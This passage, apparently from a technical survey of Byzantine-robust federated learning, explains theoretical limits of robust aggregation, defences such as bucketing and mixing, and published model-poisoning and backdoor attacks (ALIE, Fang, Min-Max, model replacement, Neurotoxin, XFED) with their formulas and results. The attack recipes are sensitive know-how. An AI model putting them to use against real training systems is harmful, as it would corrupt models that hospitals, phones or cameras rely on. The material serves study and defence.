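More training does not reduce the disagreement between clients. Suppose the ten numbers are the values of one model weight $w$ that best suit each client's data, so that a client whose best value is $a$ has the error $(w-a)^2/2$ and the gradient $w-a$. Any two clients' gradients then differ by the same amount at every $w$.

The quantity $G$ from the previous section measures this disagreement. $G^2$ is a limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients that has to hold for every model $w$:

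$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \;\leq\; G^2$$

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm, there are honest clients for whom the squared gradient of their average error remains at least on the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

The proof idea can be checked on the ten clients. Tell the server that exactly two of them are malicious. Perhaps the eight clients at 0 are honest, and the best weight is 0. Or perhaps two of the clients at 0 are malicious, and the best weight for the other eight is 0.25. Whatever weight the server settles on, it is at least 0.125 away from one of these, which gives a squared gradient of at least 0.0156. The honest gradients have a variance of 0.1875 in the second case and 0 in the first, so $G^2 = 0.1875$ covers both. The squared gradient is then at least a twelfth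 of $G^2$. With $n$ and $f$ in place of the numbers, the same calculation gives

$$\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

in at least one of the two cases. When few clients are malicious, this is of order $(f/n)\,G^2$. It grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$, where the server faces two camps of equal size.

The example also shows why no rule can be $(f,\kappa)$-robust with $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. If the eight clients at 0 are the honest ones, their variance is 0, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return 0. If the honest average is instead 0.25, that answer has a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the honest clients' variance and equals the bound $f/(n-2f) = 2/6$ times that variance.

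### When a quarter of the clients is too many

$G$ is an awkward measure, because many ordinary problems have no finite $G$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two clients and one weight. One client has the error $w^2/2$, and the other's error does not depend on $w$. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, with a variance of $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore uses a looser condition with a second constant, $B$:

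$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \;\leq\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$$

Clients' gradients may now differ more when the model is far from a good one and the average gradient is large. The two-client example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

This has a cost. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee anything for all problems of this kind once

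$$\frac{f}{n} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

With $B = 0$ this is the familiar limit of one half, and with $B^2 = 2$ it is a quarter.

An example with 100 roadside cameras, of which at most 25 are malicious, shows where the constant comes from. Fifty cameras never see a bicycle, so their data give a gradient of 0 on a weight that matters only for bicycles. Another 25 cameras report data that favour the value 0 for this weight, and the last 25 report data that favour some other value $z$. One of these two groups may be entirely malicious, but the server cannot tell which, and $z$ can be as far from 0 as you like. The error therefore has no upper limit, even though three-quarters of the cameras are honest. Among those 75, a third send some gradient $g$ and the rest send 0. Their mean is $g/3$ and their variance is $2g^2/9$, twice the square of the mean, so $B^2 = 2$. (The paper's own proof gives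 the undecided clients a very slight preference instead of none.)

Below the breakdown point, the floor on the squared gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

With 100 clients and $B^2 = 2$, the fraction after the ¼ is 1 for 20 malicious clients and 6 for 24. With $B = 0$ and 20 malicious clients, the fraction is 1/3.

Allouah and colleagues saw a similar limit in simulations for *Robust Distributed Learning*. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit from MNIST, and one to nine malicious clients sent their gradients with the sign reversed. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, described below. This fits the theorem, but another rule might still have worked in these simulations.

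The breakdown point also depends on what one can prove about the clients' data. For convex client losses and an average loss that satisfies a mild curvature condition, the paper shows that the looser condition always holds with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10, $B^2$ is 19 and the breakdown point is below 5%. But the same data may satisfy the looser condition with a much smaller $B$, so an attack by 5% of clients would not necessarily succeed.

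The floor disappears if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients vanish at that model and $G$ can be 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then reaches the true optimum, provided $B$ is small enough. They expect a perfect fit to be possible in most realistic deep learning, where models have far more weights than they need. It is impossible if honest clients give the same input different labels, as phone users do when they type different words after the same phrase.

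### Bucketing

Two remedies bring the error close to the floor by making updates more alike before they are aggregated. Both are still in use, and *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for testing defences, includes them as steps that can precede any aggregation rule, along with two forms of clipping.

Bucketing comes from Karimireddy and colleagues. In each round, the server

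1. shuffles the updates at random,
2. divides them into buckets of $s$ updates,
3. averages the updates in each bucket, and
4. applies a rule such as the median to the bucket averages.

Bucketing helps most when no client is typical. Suppose six of eleven honest clients send −1 and five send 1. The average is −0.09, but the median is −1. If the updates are shuffled and averaged in buckets of two, with one update left over, many buckets contain one of each value and average 0. The median of the bucket averages is then 0 in 87% of shuffles and −0.5 in the rest.

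Averaging updates in buckets of $s$ divides the variance between honest buckets by $s$. But one malicious update spoils a whole bucket, so the malicious share can rise by a factor of up to $s$. With 20 malicious clients among 100, up to 40% of buckets can be spoiled when $s = 2$, and up to 59% when $s = 3$. No rule can tolerate a malicious majority. The proof for Krum requires less than a quarter of the buckets to be spoiled, so with 20% of clients malicious it holds only for $s = 1$, meaning no bucketing.

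Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers, after making some digits much rarer than others. The median reached 80.4% accuracy and the geometric median 82.6%, compared with 98.8% for the plain average, because models trained with the two median rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Using buckets of two raised their accuracy to 95.6% and 97.3%, respectively.

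Bucketing helps a client less when its data are rare among the clients. In the earlier example of eight 0s and two 1s, buckets of two give five averages. The two 1s affect only one or two of these averages, so the median is still 0. The server therefore ignores the two clients that sent 1s, even if they are honest.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself. It then applies an aggregation rule to the $n$ mixed updates.

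In the example with eleven clients, a server that allows for two malicious ones averages nine updates at a time. Each −1 becomes −0.33 and each 1 becomes 0.11, so the median is −0.33 instead of −1. A server that allows for five malicious clients averages six updates at a time. Each −1 is then averaged only with other −1s, so the median stays at −1.

In the example with eight 0s and two 1s, for $f = 2$, the server replaces each 0 with the average of the eight 0s, and each 1 with the average of two 1s and six 0s, which is 0.25. The two rare clients contribute nothing to the other eight mixed updates, and the median is again 0. Bucketing at least groups a rare client with different partners each round, whereas mixing can leave the same client out of the others' averages every time.

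Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ into one with

$$\kappa' \;\leq\; \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

If $\kappa$ stays near a constant, as it does for the median, $\kappa'$ is of order $f/n$, which matches the floor. Because of the constants, though, mixing does not always lower the proved value for the median. With five malicious clients among 100, the value falls from 4.5 to 2.3, but with 20 it rises from 7.1 to 16.2. These values are upper limits, so the increase does not mean that mixing does harm.

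In their simulations on MNIST, mixing helped considerably. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very different data, the median's accuracy under the worst of five attacks was 19.5% alone, 42.8% with bucketing and 75.2% with mixing. Bucketing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 57.9% to 39.8%, while mixing raised it to 75.3%. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

Mixing also requires about as much server computation per round as Krum, since both compare every pair of updates. Bucketing adds almost no computation, so it is easier to run on a small edge server.

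Some loss can remain even if the server removes every attacker and no honest clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out that the remaining clients may hold many examples of some labels and few of others, and that weighting the clients equally does not correct this imbalance. In their method, the server learns the clients' weights along with the model, but this requires two exchanges with the clients per round instead of one.

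### Guarding against too many attackers, or too few

A server rarely knows how many clients are malicious. Write $\hat f$ for the number it guards against and $f$ for the true number.

Suppose the server guards against two attackers, but all ten clients in the first example are honest. The eight 0s might be the only honest updates, so an $(\hat f,\kappa)$-robust rule has to return 0. The true average is 0.2, so even without an attack the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the honest variance of 0.16.

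*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that the worst-case error without attackers always rises with the number of malicious clients a rule can tolerate. The squared error can be at least $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ times the variance, which is the quarter in the example. The ratio is also 0.25 for a trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end among 100 clients. It is 0.96 for the median, which tolerates almost half the clients being malicious and can't be adjusted to tolerate fewer.

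*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* extends the result to any true number of attackers. When $\hat f \geq f$, no rule that tolerates $\hat f$ malicious clients can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With 100 clients and five attackers, this is 0.06 if the server guards against five attackers, 0.27 if it guards against 20, and 0.73 if it guards against 40. The paper proves a floor of the same form, multiplied by $G^2$, for training in which clients take several steps between uploads, as in FedAvg.

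Guarding against too few attackers is worse, because the error may then have no limit. Two of the seven updates in the previous section were −10. A trimmed mean that drops only one value at each end keeps the other −10 and returns −1.2. The proof shows only that some rules fail this way. The median is unaffected because it does not use $\hat f$.

The paper also measured the trade-off with 16 clients and a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Clients' data differ greatly at $\alpha = 0.1$ and little at $\alpha = 10$.

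| $\hat f$ | No attackers, $\alpha = 0.1$ | No attackers, $\alpha = 10$ | Four attackers, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Four attackers, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers and very different data, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points when the defence guarded against one attacker too few, but by only 11 when it guarded against three too many. That favours a high $\hat f$ if an attack is likely. If nobody attacks, the most cautious setting lowers accuracy by 22 points when data differ greatly, but by only about two when they are similar. The attackers sent random noise, which is a crude attack, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same settings would perform against a skilled attacker.

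### Noise added for privacy

Updates can reveal people's data, so a client may limit the size of its update and add random noise before sending it. This is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which guarantees that what the client sends would look much the same with or without any one person's data.

The noise also makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. In the earlier example of a median over 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, the honest values had a standard deviation of 1 and the attackers could shift the result by 0.32. If privacy noise raises the standard deviation to 3, they can shift it by 0.96.

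The definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness shows the effect on a whole model. Suppose each honest client adds independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each of $d$ weights. The variance of the honest updates, at most $G^2$ before, can then rise to about $G^2 + d\tau^2$, and the guaranteed limit on the rule's squared error rises to about

$$\kappa\,(G^2 + d\tau^2)$$

Averaging the updates of 80 honest clients would leave noise with a variance of only $d\tau^2/80$. With $\kappa = 1/3$, the best possible value when 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the aggregation rule may add as much as 27 times that amount. Krum is especially affected because it returns a single client's update with all of that client's noise.

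The best estimators mentioned in the previous section would avoid the factor $d$ in the rule's error, keeping the attackers' contribution to the order of $\tau\sqrt{f/n}$. Client momentum can also average out some of the noise over many rounds. But each round reveals a little more about the data, so a client must add more noise in every round to keep the same overall privacy over a longer run.

### What a better proof or more information could change

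The argument from two indistinguishable cases applies to every algorithm that uses only the clients' updates, but a server with additional information can avoid this limit. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the server a small set of vetted data, which it uses to correct the direction of each update. The paper's convergence proof relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious clients. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because trusted data can help the server tell the two cases apart.

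The lower bounds also describe the worst case. They show that for some set of honest clients, training must fall short by at least a given amount, but a particular network of cameras or hospitals may do much better.

Upper bounds also depend on the method of proof, and researchers often call one "tight" when it matches the lower bound only up to a constant. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, the upper bound on the squared gradient after long training is $90\kappa G^2$, and the best rule it analyses has a $\kappa$ of at most 84 times the lower bound. The two bounds have the same form but differ by a factor of 7,560, so an operator could not use them to predict a model's accuracy.

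Later proofs have removed some of the apparent limits. Karimireddy and colleagues' error bound for the median with bucketing grows with the number of weights, which they suspected was due to how they measured noise. Allouah and colleagues' coefficient for the median in *Fixing by Mixing* has no such factor. The condition on $B$ for models that fit all the data has a similar history. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem needs $B^2$ below roughly $1/(30\kappa)$, while the one in *Robust Distributed Learning* needs it only below $1/\kappa$. For 10% malicious clients and the best possible $\kappa$, that is 0.27 against 8. (The stricter theorem also covers gradients computed on small random batches, and the other does not.)

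It is still unclear whether attackers inevitably slow training down too. In Allouah and colleagues' analysis in *Robust Distributed Learning*, progress per round is multiplied by $1-\kappa B^2$. With 20% malicious clients, $B^2 = 2$ and the best possible $\kappa$, training would take three times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in simulations, but left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

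## Simulated attacks that get past robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule keeps its output within some distance of the average of the honest updates, however extreme the malicious updates are. Since 2019, researchers have looked for updates that do as much harm as possible within that distance. They test these attacks in simulations, where one program runs the server, the honest clients and the attacker, so they can give the attacker access to any information they choose. An attack that needs more of this access is less of a threat to a real network.

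### Staying within the spread of honest updates

Honest clients never agree exactly on the value of a weight, and *A Little Is Enough* exploits the room this leaves. Its attack, which later papers call ALIE, aims to make the malicious value the median. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, the attacker needs $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest clients whose values lie even further out than its own. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. All the malicious clients send $\mu - z\sigma$ (or $\mu + z\sigma$), where $z$ is the largest shift that still leaves $s$ honest clients beyond it on average:

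$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - f - s}{n - f}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, $s$ is 2, the fraction is 24/26, or about 0.92, and $z$ is about 1.43. If the true gradient for one weight is 0.5 and the honest standard deviation is 1, the malicious clients send −0.93. About two honest clients send something lower, so the median is −0.93 and the server moves the weight in the wrong direction. The first version of the paper divided by all 50 clients and got $z = 1.75$, but on average only one honest client lies beyond that. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, divides by the number of honest clients, as here. Malicious clients can deviate much less when there are fewer of them. With 20 among 100 clients, $z$ is only 0.29.

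Small shifts greatly reduce accuracy if they affect every weight. The paper tested this by shifting the updates of all clients, with no defence in place. A small network for CIFAR-10 reached 59.6% accuracy without a shift, 28.4% with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and 17.5% with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. On MNIST, the larger shift lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 77.8%.

The paper then simulated an attack in which a fifth of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a form of trimmed mean and 28% under the plain average. These must be relative falls, since the model's accuracy was only 59.6% before the attack, so the resulting accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. The plain average did best because it diluted the malicious shift among all the clients, though a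 cruder attack would have defeated it.

A shift of one standard deviation is more than the limit of about 0.3 that the formula gives for so few attackers. Malicious values that far out can't be the median themselves, but they still move it towards them, as in the earlier example, where 20 malicious clients moved the median by 0.32.

ALIE requires the attacker to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not to know the aggregation rule. The attacker can make the estimate from the honest updates its own clients would have sent. The estimate is good only if the attacker has many clients and their data resembles everyone else's.

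### Close to the average but pointing the wrong way

Training reduces the model's error only if the server's step points at least roughly in the right direction. In symbols, the inner product of the true gradient $g$ and the rule's output $A$ has to be positive:

$$\langle g, A \rangle > 0$$

The inner product of the true gradient and the aggregator's output is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. When the true gradient is short, the output can be close to it and still point the opposite way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) exploited this in *Fall of Empires* with an attack they called inner product manipulation.

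They illustrate this with a single weight. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. An honest client sent this value, and it is only 0.2 from the honest average, but it has the wrong sign.

Krum rejects values far from the others, so an attack on it has to be subtler. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each malicious value has two identical neighbours and two honest ones nearby, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

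Xie and colleagues proved that when just under half of the clients are malicious, the attack reverses the median's expected step once the gradient for every weight is below $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations of the noise in honest clients' gradients. Training tends to reach this point eventually, for the same reason that Krum's guarantee stops holding late in training. The result is consistent with the proofs for the median, which limit only its distance from the honest average.

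In simulations on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the malicious ones sent the average honest gradient multiplied by a negative number. The median failed against 12 malicious clients, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum failed when 11 clients sent short reversed gradients but withstood long ones, which explains why it had passed its original test, where Blanchard and colleagues' attacker sent a long reversed gradient. Yin and colleagues had tested the median only against clients with wrong labels, whose updates probably fell on both sides of the honest ones.

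The attack is simple, but the attacker in these experiments was very strong because it saw the honest clients' gradients before sending its own and controlled almost half of all clients.

### Attacks fitted to a known rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker works out whether each weight would rise or fall without an attack. It then chooses malicious updates that push the server's result as far as possible in the opposite direction under the server's aggregation rule.

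To attack Krum, one malicious client takes the current shared model, shifts every weight by the same amount in the wrong direction, and sends the result. The attacker looks for the largest shift at which Krum still selects this model. The other malicious clients send nearly identical models so that the first one has close neighbours and therefore a good score.

To attack the trimmed mean and the median, malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest value, on the side toward which they want to move the result. In the earlier example with honest values from 0.9 to 1.2, two attackers who send 0.8 and 0.85 lower the trimmed mean to 0.97. The two who sent −10 had the same effect, because the rule drops both attackers' values either way, but 0.8 and 0.85 are harder to spot.

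Fang and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. One sees every client's model and data, while the other sees only those of the clients it controls and uses them to estimate the direction of the honest update. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the attacker with limited knowledge guessed the direction correctly for 72% of the weights with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the data differed moderately from client to client. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test digits that a neural network misclassified. In the label-flipping column, the malicious clients followed the normal training procedure but used wrongly labelled digits.

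| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker sees its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

The attacks weakened Krum most, perhaps because it relies on a single client's update. The server was given the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not have, so the set-up favoured the defence in that respect.

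Fang and colleagues found that the error on the training data kept falling as usual during their attacks, so a server watching for a sudden rise would not know to return to an earlier model. Keeping the best model from any round helped in one case, lowering the median's error from 28% to 11% when the attacker saw only its own clients, but Krum's error was still 69%.

The attack depends on the attacker correctly guessing the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on MNIST. The version designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, but raised the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15%. The version designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum's error. If an operator publishes its rule to win trust, the attacker doesn't have to guess.

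### As far from honest clients as they are from one another

Most robust rules discard updates that lie too far from the others. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still assume that the server will accept an update no further from the honest ones than they are from each other. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned this assumption into two attacks. Both start from the average honest update $\bar V$ and move a distance set by $\gamma$ in a harmful direction $p$, for instance straight back against the average:

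$$V_{\text{mal}} = \bar V + \gamma p$$

Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update's distance to every honest update is at most the largest distance between two honest updates:

$$\max_i \|V_{\text{mal}} - V_i\| \;\leq\; \max_{i,j} \|V_i - V_j\|$$

Min-Sum instead keeps the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest updates no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update.

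With one weight, Min-Max can't do much. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the largest gap between any two is 0.3, so the attacker can send 0.9 but nothing lower. The attack is more powerful when the model has many weights. In the earlier model with a million weights, a typical honest update is 10 away from the true gradient and about 14 away from other honest updates. The attacker can send an update 10 away from the average, in a direction it chooses, and still be only about 14 from each honest update.

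Honest clients' errors point in different directions and largely cancel, while malicious clients' errors all point the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, each with an error of length 10, and the server keeps all the updates and averages them. The malicious clients then shift the average by 2. If they push directly against the true gradient and it is shorter than 2, the server's step reverses direction.

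Shejwalkar and Houmansadr considered four kinds of attacker, differing in whether they know the server's aggregation rule and whether they see the honest clients' updates. An attacker who knows the rule can replace the distance limit with a direct test of whether the rule would accept its update. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, 10 of 50 clients were malicious and the attacker could not see the honest clients' updates. Accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points under the Fang attack and by 30.0 under ALIE. Under their own attack, it fell by 45.6 points when the attacker knew the rule and by 44.5 when it did not, so keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection in this case.

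Their results also show how much an attack's success depends on the set-up. Fang and colleagues raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST by 17 points with an attacker who saw everything. With the same kind of attacker and dataset, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured a loss of only 1.2 points from the Fang attack, compared with 11.0 points from their own. In their experiment, all clients held similar data, which leaves less room for a malicious update, and they counted the best model from any round rather than the last.

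(Some later attacks also imitate the correlations between honest updates, so that a malicious update resembles honest ones in more than its distance.)

### Copying one honest client

In a mimicry attack, every malicious client sends a copy of one honest client's update, so no distance test can reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

Suppose eight honest clients disagree about a weight, with four sending 0 and four sending 1. Their average is 0.5. Two malicious clients copy a client that sent 0, so the server receives six 0s and four 1s, and the median is 0. The four clients that sent 1 have no effect on the weight, and this repeats every round. If they are, for example, the only hospitals that treat children, the model may never learn from those patients.

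Mimicry does harm because clients' data differ. If all the honest updates were similar, copying one of them would only add a little noise. Mimicry exploits the limit proven in the previous section, since the server can't tell whether six clients really agree or two of them are lying.

The attacker needs to see one honest client's update before sending its own. Zhang and colleagues note that any honest client will do, so tapping a single device's connection could be enough if the update is not encrypted.

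### Why a backdoor can leave accuracy untouched

All the attacks described so far lower accuracy, so an operator who measures it will eventually see that something is wrong. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, because ordinary test data contain few or no triggers. Even if 20 of 10,000 test images set off the backdoor and the model misclassifies them all, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

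The model also has to learn the backdoor without forgetting its ordinary task. This is easy when the two don't conflict. A network with spare capacity can learn to label any digit with a white square in the corner as "zero" and still classify digits without the square as before.

*A Little Is Enough* tested this with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. The malicious clients trained on images labelled as class 0, each with a bright five-by-five square in the top left corner, and kept each weight within a fifth of a standard deviation of the average. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the attack success rate, both as percentages.

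| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

The backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST. Under the robust rules, it lowered accuracy by four to eight points on CIFAR-10, where the small network was already performing poorly on its ordinary task. An operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice even the larger drop. Plain averaging again looks safest only because the malicious changes were so small. With larger changes on MNIST, the attack succeeded on every triggered image under plain averaging, and accuracy was still 95.6%.

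### Ways to plant a backdoor and make it last

With plain averaging, one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. This attack, called model replacement, resembles Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can control an average. The attacker trains a model $w^\star$ that contains the backdoor and sends

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(w^\star - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model, $n$ the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. When the server averages, it divides by $n$ and multiplies by $\eta$, so the scaling disappears and the shared model becomes $w^\star$ plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Late in training they contribute little, because their updates are small or cancel.

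The attacker doesn't need to see any honest updates, but it does need to know or guess $n/\eta$, which clients usually can't observe, as Zhang and colleagues note. The scaled update also stands out because of its size. With 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, it is 100 times as long as the change it makes, so a simple cap on the size of updates removes most of its effect.

The full version of the attack therefore trains the malicious model to look ordinary as well. It minimises

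$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on both the ordinary and the backdoor examples, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how far the model departs from what the server would consider normal. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the backdoor weaker and harder to detect. A related attack, alternating minimisation, switches between the two aims instead of adding them up. It is designed for a single malicious client that cannot see the others' updates, but it assumes that clients hold similar data.

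In the distributed backdoor attack, an attacker who controls several clients splits the trigger among them. Each malicious client trains on only one piece, such as one of four small marks, which makes any single update harder for the server to detect. The attacker later shows the finished model all four marks together. The attacker has to assign the pieces beforehand but needs no information about honest clients.

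Edge-case backdoors use rare inputs instead of artificial marks. To attack a model that reads modern digits, for example, the attacker might mislabel digits from old handwritten records. Few honest clients hold such images, so their training does little to correct the error, and the operator's test data will rarely reveal it. If the operator caps the size of updates, the attacker can restrict its training to keep its update within the cap. The attacker must know roughly what the cap is and have inputs that are rare among the honest clients.

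Backdoors tend to fade once the malicious clients stop taking part, because honest clients keep changing the same weights. Neurotoxin, another attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients barely change. Suppose honest training pushes one weight back by 0.01 per round and another by 0.0001. A malicious change of 0.05 would disappear from the first weight in five rounds but last 500 in the second. Most of the length of a typical honest update comes from a small share of the weights, so an attacker has many barely changed weights to choose from.

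Neurotoxin finds the weights that change least by tracking changes in the shared model, which any client that takes part repeatedly can observe. The attacker therefore needs no inside knowledge, which makes Neurotoxin more plausible in practice than attacks that rely on seeing honest updates. The attack matters most in cross-device training, where a malicious phone may take part only once or twice.

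### Fake clients and steady pressure

Cao and Gong's MPAF (2022) is designed for an attacker who enrols fake clients instead of taking over real ones. The fake clients have no data and do no training. They send a greatly enlarged version of the difference between the current shared model and a model with random weights, to drag the shared model towards a useless one. The attacker needs only the model that the server sends to every participant. But many defences can easily recognise enlarged updates.

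*PoisonedFL* (2024) attributes part of the weakness of earlier attacks to inconsistent pushes from one round to the next. In ALIE, the Fang attack and MPAF, the malicious clients act together within a round, but nothing ensures that they push in the same direction in the next one. Pushes in different directions partly cancel, especially when a defence has already made each one small. If malicious clients move a weight by 0.01 in a random direction in each of 100 rounds, it typically ends up about 0.1 from where it would have been, compared with 1.0 if they always push the same way.

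PoisonedFL uses fake clients and keeps their malicious updates consistent over many rounds. The attack works only if the attacker stays enrolled for a long time and the server doesn't check whether clients are genuine devices. Emulators make fake clients cheap to run, but a server that verifies hardware could exclude them all at once.

### Attackers who never communicate

Most of these attacks also assume that the malicious clients coordinate, either to share what they know about honest updates or to send nearly identical ones. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this coordination is hard to sustain. An attacker who controls many phones would have to keep them in contact through a command server. Firewalls may detect the server, and losing it would end the attack. Phones also join and leave training unpredictably. In the XFED attack, each malicious client works alone, as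 it might if malware had infected many devices and then received no further instructions.

Each client first trains honestly to get $\phi$, and then sends

$$\phi_{\text{mal}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

which moves it a distance $\mu$ in the reverse direction. The problem is to choose $\mu$ without seeing how much honest clients differ. XFED estimates it from the shared models of past rounds, on the assumption that the typical change from one round to the next reflects the spread of honest updates.

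The paper's formulas define $\phi$ as the client's whole trained model, so the reverse direction points towards a model with all-zero weights. All clients start a round from the same shared model and end up with similar models, which would explain how attackers can push in nearly the same direction without communicating.

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients that had similar data. The first row instead gives the accuracy without an attack.

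| Attack | What the attacker has | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | – | 86.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Fang | all its clients' updates, and the rule | 72.2 | 34.6 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
| ALIE | all its clients' updates | 38.9 | 18.8 | 38.6 | 22.4 |
| Min-Max | all its clients' updates | 22.1 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Min-Sum | all its clients' updates | 23.6 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
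| MPAF | fake clients | 76.5 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| PoisonedFL | fake clients | 62.4 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 3.5 |
| XFED | one device per attacker | 76.5 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 21.9 |

On this dataset, at least one other attack did more damage than XFED under each of the three robust rules, although the paper claims that XFED outperforms the others in almost all cases. The Fang attack and PoisonedFL did clearly more damage than XFED against the median. XFED came close to the best attack against both the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, even though it uses far less information. Against plain averaging, it reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

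XFED had a larger lead over other attacks against some newer defences. Against one that clips updates and then groups similar ones, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 63.2 points, while no other attack reduced it by more than 20.1. On MNIST, XFED broke five of the tested defences with just 5% of clients malicious. FLTrust, in which the server checks updates against a small trusted dataset, limited the loss from XFED on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 points.

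XFED still needs a client that takes part often enough to observe how the shared model changes. A hospital or a fixed camera would receive the model every round. A phone that joins once would have no history to estimate from, unless malware on it had stored earlier copies of the model.

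## Simulated defences that use trusted data, past behaviour or grouping

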